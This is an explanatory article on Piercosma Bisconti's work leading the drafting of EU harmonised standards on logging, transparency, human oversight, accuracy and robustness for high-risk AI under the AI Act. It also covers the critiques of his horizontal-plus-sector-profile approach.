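# Piercosma Bisconti's work on the European standards for trustworthy AI

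## How a European standard gets legal force, and what Bisconti does in the process

Piercosma Bisconti, listed in some records as Piercosma Bisconti Lucidi, is an Italian researcher in the ethics of artificial intelligence. He has led the drafting of the AI trustworthiness framework, a series of draft European standards on logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The framework supports the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It concerns high-risk AI systems, which face the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban because of the use or product they are in, such as recruitment or medical devices. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, must show that the system meets those requirements. The framework is meant to offer a recognised way of doing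 so.

A conference biography of June 2024, *Mr Piercosma Bisconti*, describes Bisconti as project leader of the framework, a researcher at Italy's National Interuniversity Consortium for Computer Science (CINI) and a co-founder of the company DEXAI – Artificial Ethics. He has a doctorate in the philosophy of technology from the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa. An undated biography from OpenWebSearch.eu adds an earlier post as ethics officer at ERCEA, the European Commission agency that manages European Research Council grants. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, February 2026), a white paper on the whole standards effort, lists both under an engineering department at Sapienza University of Rome.

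Bisconti's link to DEXAI is a relevant interest because the firm advises companies on the ethical development of AI. According to *DEXAI*, a partner page of LUCIA, a research project for which the firm handles ethics, DEXAI builds evaluation models that help clients and institutions judge the design and impact of AI technologies. Someone who drafts a compliance standard learns early what it will require, and a consultancy could profit from that knowledge. Neither description mentions advice on the AI Act, and the experts who write standards commonly have outside jobs. When the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the affiliations of the experts on the AI committee, the European Commission answered in August 2025 that it held no documents showing them. Bisconti's link to DEXAI is public because his biographies mention it.

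### From the AI Act to the Official Journal

Since 1985, legislators have written much of EU product law as general "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards. The AI Act works the same way. Article 15, for instance, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not specify how many errors a recruitment tool or a diagnostic aid may make.

The Commission fills such gaps by issuing a standardisation request, a formal order for standards. For the AI Act, it sent one to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. The first version, M/593, dates from May 2023, before the Act was final. An amended version, M/613, replaced it in June 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten subjects, and the framework covers five of them. Other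 standards cover risk management, data, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the law before anyone sells or uses it). CEN and CENELEC may decline a request, but they accepted the 2023 one.

A committee of experts, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), then does the drafting. European Commission officials attend its meetings. In its reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in September 2025, the Commission said seven officials were registered as observers and counsellors, five of them from the AI Office unit that handles regulation and compliance. They explain the law and point out problems, but they have no vote and don't write any of the text. They still have influence, because drafters have good reason to listen to the institution that will later accept or reject their work. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed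 and commented on all the draft standards for the AI Act.

Once a draft is ready, the national standards bodies collect comments and vote on it in a stage called the public enquiry. The drafters work through the comments, and the national bodies then normally hold a formal vote. If the draft passes, it becomes a European standard adopted by CEN and CENELEC, but adoption alone gives it no special standing under the AI Act.

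That standing depends on the Commission's assessment of the finished text. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it relies on its own staff to assess the AI standards, with help from its Joint Research Centre, and described the use of outside consultants as past practice. Bisconti and Galisai write instead that independent consultants appointed by the Commission examine how the standard matches the law. The Commission's account is the one to follow, since it concerns these specific standards and the Commission's own arrangements.

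If the assessment is favourable, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal of the European Union. This citation creates the presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that a high-risk AI system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission explains in a set of answers to common questions that public authorities then have the burden of proving that the system does not comply. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission describes manufacturers as "automatically deemed compliant", which is too strong if an authority can still prove otherwise. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, after which the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

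Because a private committee's text thus acquires public legal effect, the Court of Justice stressed in its 2016 James Elliott Construction judgment that the Commission has a duty to monitor in detail how harmonised standards (standards written at the Commission's request to support EU law) are made. In the 2024 Public.Resource.Org case, it recognised an overriding public interest in their disclosure. Corporate Europe Observatory infers that the drafting must be open, with published minutes and declared interests. The Commission accepts the duty to monitor but regards standardisation as a private activity, driven by the market and by consensus. Neither disputes that the Commission decides which texts gain legal effect, but they disagree about how far it is also responsible for the way those texts are written.

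Providers do not have to follow a harmonised standard, but those that do not must still meet the legal requirements in full and devise their own evidence of doing so. For accuracy, a provider would have to choose the measures, justify the choice, document the tests and defend all of it before an assessor or authority who may never have seen evidence in that form. Bisconti and Galisai describe this as defending a proprietary approach line by line. Luca Nannini, another editor of the framework, argues in his StandICT.eu fellowship profile that small firms cannot afford such custom-made assessments. Nannini has a stake in the standard's success, but the point is plausible, and it means that small companies may have less choice in practice than in law.

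### Verbs and Annex ZA

Bisconti and Galisai set out the auxiliary verbs that determine what a standard requires. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. Suppose a clause read, "The provider shall record which version of the model produced each output." A provider that skipped this step could not claim to have followed the standard. If the clause used "should" instead, the provider could skip the step and still make the claim. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) concluded in its October 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity. A committee that changes a verb therefore changes what a provider can prove by citing the standard, although the AI Act's own requirements stay the same.

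Annex ZA, a table at the back of a harmonised standard, then matches the standard's clauses to the articles of the law. (The standardisation request calls it Annex Z.) The table shows which legal requirements the presumption covers. Suppose it matched the clauses on logging to every paragraph but one of Article 12, on record-keeping. A provider that followed those clauses would have the presumption for the listed paragraphs and would have to prove compliance with the remaining one by other means.

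For that reason the European Commission attached detailed conditions to the annex. The annex must list the relevant requirements that the standard omits or only partly covers. Where the standard defines a term differently from the Act, the annex must note the difference and state that the Act's definition prevails. A clause that only refers the reader to another standard may not be presented as covering the legal requirements addressed there. Bisconti and Galisai want the matching to be traceable clause by clause, because a vague table weakens the presumption of conformity and makes litigation more likely. This concerns drafters as well as lawyers, since an experienced engineer can write a sound test method and still fail to connect it to the legal requirement it is meant to support.

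### Who writes the framework

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, after two years of preparatory work in a focus group. The committee has about 200 direct experts from some 25 countries and more than 1,000 others at national level, according to *Standards as a pathway to AI Act compliance and beyond*, a set of slides by Sebastian Hallensleben (January 2026). Experts join through their national standards body. The five working groups cover strategic advice, operational aspects, engineering aspects, foundational and societal aspects, and cybersecurity.

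Working Group 4, on foundational and societal aspects, drafts the framework. Its Task Group 3 does the writing, according to StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024), a notice by one of the group's contributors. A working draft went out to the experts of the national bodies on 12 November 2024, and they had until 10 December to comment. Each country organises this in its own way. In Germany, a subcommittee on trustworthiness at the national body, DIN, follows the European group's drafts, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

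The drafters also have to get people with conflicting interests to agree. Hallensleben counts consensus among all the relevant stakeholders as a product of standardisation, alongside the documents. He says it has to span providers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems), large and small companies, EU and non-EU firms, industry and civil society, and even the safety and security professions. So a clause in the framework may record what all these parties could accept rather than what its editor thought best.

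A project leader is responsible for one document or series, with limited power to decide what it says. Nannini's profile gives an idea of the daily work: editing the text from the enquiry to the final vote, preparing Annex ZA and the accompanying checklists, and keeping the draft consistent with other working groups' standards on risk management and quality management. Whoever drafts the text has real influence over its structure and wording, and over which compromise the experts consider first. But the Commission's request sets the subjects, the experts have to agree on the text, the national bodies vote on it, and the Commission assesses the result.

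A project leader looks after a text, while a convenor looks after the process and people of a whole working group, which may have several such projects under way. In StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence*, Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug, convenor of the cybersecurity group, describes the convenor's job as organisation, project support and liaison with the other committees in the field.

Bisconti's fellowship profile, StandICT.eu's *Piercosma Bisconti Lucidi*, gives his role as "chair", most likely as a loose term for a leading position in a project. Hallensleben, not Bisconti, chaired JTC 21 in January 2026 and signed the slides as its chair. The label does not seem to refer to Working Group 4 either, since working groups have convenors. The website's labels are unreliable in any case. Its page for the first part of the framework, *AI trustworthiness framework*, labels both Patrick Bezombes and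 Enrico Panai "convenor". "Project leader", the title in the 2024 biography, fits the work that Bisconti describes.

### Fellowships, and the role in late 2026

StandICT.eu is an EU-funded programme that pays European experts to take part in standardisation, and it has supported Bisconti's work on the framework with five fellowships. StandICT.eu's *OC#4 2026* lists four of them in consecutive funding rounds, the third to the sixth of the programme's 2026 edition. The programme published its reports on those rounds between July 2024 and May 2025. The 40 fellowships in the fourth round totalled EUR 343,024 (StandICT.eu, 2024), an average of just under EUR 8,600, and the averages for the next two rounds were close to that. Bisconti's individual awards may have been higher or lower. A fellowship of this size pays for meetings and some months of part-time work, so an expert needs another employer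 or a business, which is one reason why interests like the one in DEXAI are common.

The stated aims changed little from one fellowship to the next. The framework is meant to strengthen public trust in AI and to give companies, especially small ones, an "entry point" so that they do not have to gather their obligations from many standards. The fourth fellowship added support for international work on human oversight. For the fifth, which is undated, Bisconti's StandICT.eu profile lists the more specific aims of providing common assessment criteria for notified bodies, the outside organisations that check conformity, and a basis for training auditors.

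Two of these aims could affect DEXAI's business, in opposite ways. The fifth fellowship is supposed to make providers less dependent on external consultancy, which would reduce business for advisory firms. The fourth was meant to help make ethics a professional role, which would bring more business to an ethics company. Both are forecasts Bisconti made as an applicant. They show what he told a funder he was trying to do, but they aren't evidence of whether the standard will favour anyone.

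It is uncertain whether Bisconti still led the project in late 2026. The biography that calls him project leader is from June 2024. His StandICT.eu profile still had the "chair" label in November 2026, but it is undated and may be old, since it still listed CINI as his employer months after the white paper from Sapienza. In a profile that was online in December 2026 but is also undated, Nannini claims to lead Part 2 (transparency), Part 4 (accuracy) and Part 5 (robustness), and to share the leadership of Part 3 (human oversight). If that description is current, Bisconti no longer leads the whole series alone, though he may lead Part 1 (logging), co-lead Part 3, or both.

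## What the AI trustworthiness framework requires of high-risk systems

The framework takes its subject matter from four articles of the AI Act. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime, so that someone can later trace how it functioned. Article 13 concerns transparency towards deployers rather than the public. Deployers must be able to interpret the system's output and use it properly, and the provider must give them instructions covering the system's purpose, limits, accuracy and foreseeable risks. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (relying too much on a machine's output), disregard its output and stop it. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness here means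 resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings.

Article 12 lists the events to record for only one kind of biometric system, and Article 14 does not specify how quickly a person must be able to step in. The Commission's standardisation request lists the duties in these articles as numbered items. According to *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, an undated StandICT.eu call for experts, the framework addresses items 3 to 7.

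| Subject | Article of the AI Act | Item in the request | Part of prEN 18229 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Transparency | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| Human oversight | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| Robustness | 15 | 7 | 5 |

### From one document to five

The division into five parts is recent. DIN dates the start of the project to April 2024, when the committee planned a single document. StandICT.eu's *Improving the trustworthiness of AI systems with a harmonized standard*, another undated notice, describes "high-level horizontal requirements", which apply to AI systems in every sector, and a method for adapting them to particular stakeholders, domains or applications. The working draft of November 2024 was an "entry point" to other standards. According to StandICT.eu's invitation to comment, the draft referred readers to separate standards for risk management, quality management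 and conformity assessment, and to others for more detailed requirements on accuracy, data, logging and cybersecurity.

The drafters sent a provisional text to the Commission in February 2025. By April the working group had received the Commission's preliminary assessment, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), co-produced by the European Trade Union Confederation. In June the newsletter reported that the group would soon decide whether to split the standard, "depending on the different progress of each subject". By August the group had split it. Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, as the Serbian standards body, ISS, recorded at the time, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness.

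That arrangement lasted until early 2026. In March ISS registered a new Part 3 covering both transparency and human oversight, but by the end of May DIN had a Part 3 on human oversight alone. DIN opened its project for Part 5, on robustness, on 4 August. The committee does not seem to have explained these later splits publicly, but uneven progress would account for them too. The logging text was ready for the public enquiry in May, and keeping it with the slower subjects would have delayed it.

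The content also changed. In 2025 the stated scope still included high-level requirements and the method for adapting them. The 2026 scope statements each cover "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" on one subject and describe the document as not specific to any sector. They no longer mention the method for adapting the requirements. A separate technical report on the architecture of the AI Act standards has taken over part of the old entry-point role. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes that report as explaining how the standards relate to each other and to the law.

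StandICT.eu's pages list Bisconti among the fellows involved in Parts 1 and 2, but not Parts 3 or 4. The pages are undated, and they are weak evidence of whose ideas remain in each part, because Parts 1 to 3 all come from a text whose drafting he led.

### What a system has to log

The logging draft, prEN 18229-1, has the most public text of any part of the framework. (Its page headers give the number as prEN 18226-1, apparently by mistake.) The May 2026 draft defines an event broadly, as any change of state or of a set of circumstances over time. Examples include a rising sensor value, a fall in prediction accuracy, a jump in processor use and a change in security status. An expected change that does not happen also counts, such as when a patient monitor should receive a reading every minute and none arrives.

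No provider could record everything that fits this definition, so much of the draft is about selection. The system's logging must serve four purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system could come to present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- supporting post-market monitoring, the provider's tracking of the system after its release;
- letting deployers monitor how the system operates;
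- meeting special requirements for remote biometric identification.

All four come almost word for word from Article 12, and overlap like this is why critics say the framework repeats the law. The draft adds more in its definitions. A system "presents a risk" if it could harm health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. A substantial modification, which could include unplanned retraining, is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

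According to a note in the draft, the provider may not have identified these risks before the system reached the market. A list of events fixed at launch would then miss some relevant events, so the draft has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log.

### Traceability and retention

The provider must also decide how much traceability the system needs. For the purposes of Article 12, the draft explains traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This requires less than explaining individual outputs. For example, a log could show that a recruitment tool ran the approved version on the right kind of vacancy without showing why it ranked one applicant below another.

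The provider sets the level starting from its risk analysis. The draft takes three definitions from the risk-management standard. Harm is injury, damage to health or interference with fundamental rights; a hazard is a potential source of harm; and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. The provider answers a table of questions about the hazardous situations it has identified, and the answers determine which additional requirements apply. One question is whether any of the associated harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must ensure that the logs last until the harm can be identified and attributed. The free sample of the draft ends in that row of the table, and the standards bodies sell the full version.

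The row could greatly affect how long logs are kept. Article 19 obliges providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers. If a diagnostic aid missed a tumour that doctors found two years later, a log kept for only six months would be gone, but the draft's rule would have preserved the evidence. Hospitals or providers would, however, hold sensitive data for longer. Article 19 allows data protection law to override the six-month minimum, and a clause in the draft covers log protection and privacy together.

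To apply the logging draft, a provider also needs three other documents: the risk-management standard, the quality-management standard and ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging that European and international experts developed in parallel. The draft lists all three as normative references, which makes some or all of their content part of its requirements.

According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the international logging standard provides the technical specification, while the European one adapts it to the AI Act and supplies Annex ZA. This division follows the Vienna Agreement of 1991, under which CEN and the international body ISO try to avoid duplicating work. *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German electrical engineering association VDE, which also sells consulting on the subject, summarises the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970. Under that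 draft, logging starts in three contexts: routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. Entries include error codes, severity, retry attempts and time stamps. The provider may build the logging component in software, hardware or both, and no data format is compulsory.

### From hazard to log entry: a biometric example

Article 12 prescribes a minimum log for only one use, remote biometric identification. These systems identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. After an assault at a railway station, for example, the police might run the recorded footage through such a system to find out whether anyone on a watchlist passed the cameras.

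The appliedAI Institute, a German organisation, divides risk-based logging into five steps. The provider describes the system's scope and planned changes, lists the situations that could lead to a risk or a substantial modification, sets validation conditions, defines what to log for each risk, and then builds the logging.

In the station case, one hazard is a false match. The hazardous situation arises when officers rely on it, and the harm is the arrest of an innocent person. Dim footage makes a false match more likely, and so does a lower similarity threshold, the score above which the system reports that two faces match. The provider would probably have to treat the harm as irreversible, because time spent in custody can't be restored. The logs would then have to be kept long enough for the wrongful arrest to come to light and for someone to establish its cause.

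With this analysis done, the provider can add events to the legal minimum. The record of one match might contain the following, with invented details:

| What the system records | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Period of use | 3 May, 14:02 to 14:47 | Article 12(3) |
| Reference database | Watchlist, version 212 | Article 12(3) |
| Input that led to the match | Face image from camera 4 | Article 12(3) |
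| People who verified the result | Reviewers 118 and 305 | Article 12(3) |
| Change of threshold | From 0.80 to 0.72 at 13:55 | Provider's risk analysis |
| Image quality | Below the tested range | Provider's risk analysis |

If the arrested person complains a year later, an investigator can see that someone lowered the threshold seven minutes before the search, and that the image was worse than the ones the provider had tested the system on. With only the four compulsory items, the investigator could identify the reviewers but would not see either problem.

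In the draft's published contents lists, the English version has a heading for the reference database, one of the compulsory items, but DIN's edition does not. DIN's edition may cover it under another heading. Article 12 requires the record either way, so the provider's duty is the same, but the difference could affect how much of the article Annex ZA can list as covered.

### Human oversight

The log names two reviewers because Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a biometric match separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this rule for police and border authorities. A log cannot show whether the reviewers looked carefully. The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has clauses on reviewers' independence and competence, the interface they use, and technical ways to prevent unreviewed identifications from being released. DIN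 sells the draft but publishes its table of contents, which lists the topics but not the wording of the requirements.

As with logging, the work on oversight starts from risk management. The headings cover risk scenarios, then the time available for a reaction, then the selection and documentation of oversight measures. These measures fall into three categories. In retrospective review, a person checks outputs afterwards. In alert-triggered intervention, a person steps in when a signal alerts them, and in continuous monitoring, a person watches throughout. The choice presumably depends heavily on the reaction time. A recruiter can correct a bad ranking the next morning, but a review the next morning is too late if a machine's movement has already injured someone.

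The draft has one clause for cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible and another on overload and conflict. Article 14 gives little practical guidance on these problems, so the wording of the clauses will matter a good deal to makers of fast systems.

Article 14 lets the provider build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The second option could tempt a provider to leave a danger in the product and tell the deployer to watch for it. Part 3 sets conditions for measures that deployers implement, and it has a clause on "limitations on residual risk", the risk that remains after all precautions. Judging by its heading, the clause seems to limit how much danger the provider may leave for the deployer to watch for.

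The draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias and one on testing for it. The Act requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias, so a compulsory test would go further. A provider might insert some wrong outputs into a trial and count how many the reviewers catch. It is unclear from the heading whether the test is mandatory ("shall") or recommended ("should"). The two clauses together take up less than a page, compared with about two pages for biometric systems.

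The draft then sets functional requirements for four kinds of intervention: disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it, and bringing the system to a safe state. These correspond to powers that Article 14 gives the overseer. A manager using a recruitment tool disregards its output by ignoring a ranking, overrides it by inviting a candidate the tool rejected, and reverses it by withdrawing a rejection that has already gone out. A safe state for this tool could mean that it stops sending decisions. A safe state is harder to define for a machine in motion, because an abrupt stop can itself be dangerous.

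### Transparency, accuracy and robustness

Much less is public about the other three parts. Catalogues give different titles for Part 2. DIN lists it as "Accuracy and robustness", although the abstract below covers only transparency. StandICT.eu and Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, both call it "Transparency". DIN opened its project in September 2025, when Part 2 did cover accuracy and robustness, so its title is most likely out of date. DIN's entry for Part 1 has the new title, "Logging", but still has the abstract of the old, comprehensive framework.

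The abstract of Part 2 adds only that the document is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. That fits Article 13, under which the provider must give information to the deployer. According to the early StandICT.eu notice on the single framework, deployers cannot oversee a system unless the providers upstream give them the information they need. The notice also described the duties as hard to assign, because the Act's categories, such as provider, importer and distributor, do not match the roles that industry uses in developing AI.

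In January 2026, the working group went through the last requests for changes to a joint text on accuracy and robustness and prepared to send it to the Commission. Parts 4 and 5 probably build on that text. StandICT.eu's one-line scope for Part 4 is the same as for the other parts, except that the subject is "accuracy", and DIN's entry for Part 5 has no abstract. It is therefore unclear whether Part 4 will set any minimum level of accuracy or only require providers to choose and justify their measures.

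Some of the measuring methods are in other documents. The draft prEN ISO/IEC 23282 covers how to select, apply and interpret evaluation methods for systems that process language, and prEN 18281 is a comparable document for computer vision. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, including statistical methods for assessing it. The 2024 working draft referred readers to ISO/IEC 23282 for detail on accuracy, and Part 4 may do the same.

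### The companion standards

A provider of a high-risk system will need several standards besides the framework. Portail Qualité's data sheet gives their numbers as of July 2026:

- **Risk management:** prEN 18228, which sets out a process for identifying and controlling risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
- **Data:** prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of the datasets that developers use for training, validation and testing.
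- **Bias:** prEN 18283, on unintended bias that comes from the data or from the design of the model.
- **Cybersecurity:** prEN 18282.
- **Quality management:** EN 18286, on the provider's own organisation and procedures.

Only EN 18286 had been adopted by then, and CEN-CENELEC announced it in *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The drafts on logging and human oversight both build on the risk-management standard, which was still a draft itself. If what counts as a hazardous situation changes in that standard, what providers have to log will change too.

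## Bisconti's case for general standards completed by sector rules

The public drafts show how a provider should decide what to log and how people can intervene, but they set no minimum accuracy for a system. Bisconti thinks a general standard should leave such numbers out. He argues that it should set how providers test and document their systems, while separate standards for fields such as medicine or rail transport set the results those systems must reach.

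A slide in Bisconti Lucidi's *AI Act e standard* (2024), from an October talk at the Italian accreditation body ACCREDIA, lists four difficulties in standardising AI but offers no solutions. The same requirements have to serve very different sectors. Regulating AI as if it were a product is complicated. Requirements can conflict, as privacy and accuracy do when a model predicts better with more personal data. The AI Act also overlaps with sector law, for instance on medical devices and insurance. In their white paper of February 2026, Bisconti and Galisai propose a solution that addresses the differences between sectors, the product problem and the overlapping laws, but not the conflicts between requirements.

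### Why AI is hard to standardise

A test method is ready for a standard when two laboratories can follow it and get the same result. Bisconti and Galisai give several reasons why this is difficult with AI. One is that the same model can answer the same input differently from one run to the next. A laboratory can suppress this variation by fixing the random seed (the number that starts off the model's random choices) and the versions of the hardware and software. But it would then be testing conditions that few users ever meet, because in real use the system may run on many machines under changing load, and its provider keeps updating it.

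Providers also depend on data they do not control. The maker of a recruitment tool may train it on CVs that another company collected and labelled, or on poorly documented open data. Requiring full control over all data would block legitimate development, but a standard that ignored data would miss a major cause of bad behaviour. Bisconti and Galisai therefore want the required level of control to depend on the system's impact and on how likely bad data are to make it fail.

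Evaluation is also immature. Models can often score well on benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare them, through superficial pattern matching, and a small change in the data can cause a large drop in performance. Bias depends so much on context that a single score reveals little about it. The white paper instead recommends families of tests, including attempts by testers to make the system misbehave. But giving testers more freedom makes two laboratories less likely to agree.

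Bisconti and Galisai had both worked on *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of this problem. It compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the EU's list of risky capabilities and tendencies in general-purpose AI models. A language model sorted the questions, and the researchers checked its classifications against those of human experts on a sample of 597. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned made-up answers and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight or replicate itself.

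These figures depend on which benchmarks the team chose. It left out coding and mathematics tests, and two of the six benchmarks supply almost nine-tenths of the questions. The AI Act also sets different rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Still, the study shows that a huge number of test questions can leave a legal category completely untested, and the same could happen with a recruitment tool.

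AI systems also change after launch because providers retrain them, and the conditions they operate in grow less like their training data. One test at launch is therefore not enough, but a full evaluation after every update could cost too much. A standard has to distinguish what the provider can monitor continuously, what needs periodic testing and which changes require a formal reassessment.

Finally, for many AI systems nobody can give a mechanistic explanation that engineers would accept as proof of safety. An engineer can use a bridge's design to calculate the load it will bear, but has no comparable calculation for a large neural network. The evidence has to come from tests and statistics, with an argument that connects it to the claim of safety.

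### General methods and sector thresholds

Bisconti and Galisai add that AI is usually one component of a larger system. A model that predicts equipment failures has little direct effect. The risk comes from how the people around it respond, for example if operators stop believing its warnings after too many false alarms. So no single performance threshold can suit every sector. A share of missed cases that could be acceptable for a content moderation service would be too high for a tool that diagnoses disease.

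Bisconti and colleagues propose two layers of standards. General, or "horizontal", standards would require every provider to declare the system's purpose and operating conditions, analyse its hazards, and link each hazard to a control and each control to a test. These standards would also define families of test methods and the form the evidence should take. A sectoral profile would then choose among those tests and add thresholds and operating conditions. The general standards would contain "hooks" where a profile can insert its own targets.

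A general robustness standard, for instance, might define tests for how a model handles unfamiliar data, how it fails under stress, and how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right (calibration). A profile for clinical triage could use those tests and require a minimum sensitivity (the share of urgent patients the model identifies) and specificity (the share of non-urgent patients it correctly classes as non-urgent). It could also require good calibration for each of several demographic groups. A rail profile could set different limits for the same tests, and laboratories could reuse their tools and skills.

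Laboratories need a definition of reproducibility that tolerates varying outputs. Bisconti and Galisai define it as the stability of measured properties under controlled variation. The laboratory first measures the system with fixed seeds and versions. It then varies the conditions to imitate real use and reports how much the result changes. The provider supplies the test environment and declares which components behave randomly.

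The results then go into an assurance case, a structured argument from the evidence to a claim about safety, with a statement of the remaining risk. The provider updates it after retraining or when the data or operating conditions change, and decides in advance which changes will trigger a new evaluation.

### A triage model under both layers

Suppose a model marks which patients arriving at a hospital need urgent care. The numbers here are invented. The provider declares that sensitivity will stay within 0.03 of its mean, and a laboratory tests the model ten times under slightly different conditions. The results are 0.91, 0.92, 0.92, 0.93, 0.93, 0.93, 0.93, 0.94, 0.94 and 0.95, with a mean of 0.93.

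| Check | Requirement | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| General stability check | Every run within 0.03 of the mean | Largest difference: 0.02 | Pass |
| Clinical profile | Mean sensitivity of at least 0.95 | 0.93 | Fail |

The model consistently misses about seven in every hundred urgent patients, but the profile allows only five. Because the laboratory reports every run, the provider cannot advertise just the one that reached 0.95. The assurance case contains evidence that the model performs stably but not that it catches enough urgent patients, so an assessor can see exactly where the argument fails.

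The provider could raise sensitivity by making the model classify more patients as urgent. That would also produce more false alarms and longer waits for patients who really are urgent, so a triage profile needs a minimum specificity too.

Unlike this one, a real profile would have to specify whether the mean or the worst run must reach 0.95, and how many patients the test must include. With only 200 urgent patients, the 95% confidence interval around 0.93 would extend above 0.95, so the test could not rule out that the model met the threshold. Repeating the test ten times on the same patients would not remove that uncertainty.

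The strictness of the stability check also depends on the permitted variation the provider declares. A provider that declared 0.10 instead of 0.03 would find the check very easy to pass. Bisconti and Galisai want limits that preserve safety and performance, but what preserves safety differs between a hospital and a warehouse, so even the general check may need a sector-specific limit.

The white paper argues for the scheme but reports no trial of it. It includes no example of a provider assembling such evidence, or of two laboratories applying the same general tests to one system and reaching the same verdict. The claim that independent laboratories could agree in this way most needs testing.

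### Whether the general layer adds enough to the law

General standards without thresholds could do little more than restate the AI Act. In *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis at Télécom Paris, Gornet (2025) warned that the framework might largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements. The thesis draws partly on semi-structured interviews with 16 JTC 21 experts between April and October 2024. Gornet and a colleague chose people from different kinds of organisation, including large technology companies, small firms, universities and consumer groups. Six specialised in computer science, five specialised in the standards process, and the other five came from fields such as law and philosophy or represented interest groups.

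A sample chosen for variety can show which worries exist in a committee, but not how common they are. The interviews also took place while the framework was still a single document. The later logging draft partly confirms Gornet's worry, although its rule on keeping logs after irreversible harm goes beyond the Act.

Some interviewees held views similar to Bisconti's. One described the framework's requirements as an intermediate level between the law and very technical rules, useful for getting started but not precise enough to set a threshold. Another said, "AI is not a product. AI is a component of products." The interviewees disagreed about why standards stay general. Those from industry tended to blame immature methods, while academics suspected that companies preferred rules that would constrain them less. Bisconti and Galisai discuss only the technical reasons, so they don't address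 the suspicion that some participants would be content if the profiles were never written.

Gornet agrees with Bisconti that requirements need context. Fairness between groups directly affects people when a system selects job applicants, but hardly matters when it compares types of construction parts. They disagree about the standards' legal effect. Bisconti and Galisai expect general standards to carry the presumption of conformity. Gornet wants CEN and CENELEC to adopt the framework as a starting point, but does not want the Commission to cite it in the Official Journal. The committee would then turn to standards for particular technologies and sectors, which could gain the presumption once the Commission requested them.

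Suppose the Commission cited a general accuracy standard before any clinical profile existed for the triage model. If Annex ZA listed the duty of appropriate accuracy as fully covered, the provider could measure a sensitivity of 0.93, document it correctly and gain the presumption of conformity, although nobody had decided whether 0.93 was enough. If the annex listed the duty as only partly covered, the provider would itself have to justify the figure. This could close the loophole that worries Gornet, but providers would lose some of the legal certainty that makes a standard attractive. The white paper does not discuss this situation.

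Gornet also doubts that sector standards can simply follow later. Once a general standard has defined accuracy or transparency, a sector committee can hardly define it differently, even if another meaning would suit its field better. Hooks let a profile add thresholds, but they do not solve this problem of definitions.

Bisconti has pointed out that the terms are unsettled. *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness* (Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues, 2024) notes that "transparency" can mean informing people about a system's goals and functioning, or building a system that is not a black box. It also describes trustworthiness as something people attribute to a system when it meets their expectations. Doctors and train drivers expect different things, which is an argument for sectoral profiles. But on this account, a system could pass every test and its users might still not trust it. The white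 paper, which emphasizes evidence for auditors, does not address that possibility.

Gornet acknowledges that the alternative has drawbacks. Providers would go without a presumption of conformity for some time, which would hurt small companies most. A firm whose language model served schools, employers and courts would have to follow several standards for one product. Horizontal standards would still be needed for sectors without their own.

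### Who decides what is good enough

In *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation for AI Regulation*, a 2026 University of Sassari thesis, Tartaro argues that several core requirements of the AI Act depend on value judgements. The Act calls for acceptable risk, appropriate accuracy and commensurate human oversight. To turn these into thresholds, someone has to decide which risks to tolerate and whose interests should prevail. For example, a test can measure how many urgent patients a model misses, but someone still has to judge how many missed patients are tolerable in return for shorter waits. If the standards leave such decisions open, providers and assessors make them, perhaps while presenting them as neutral technical checks.

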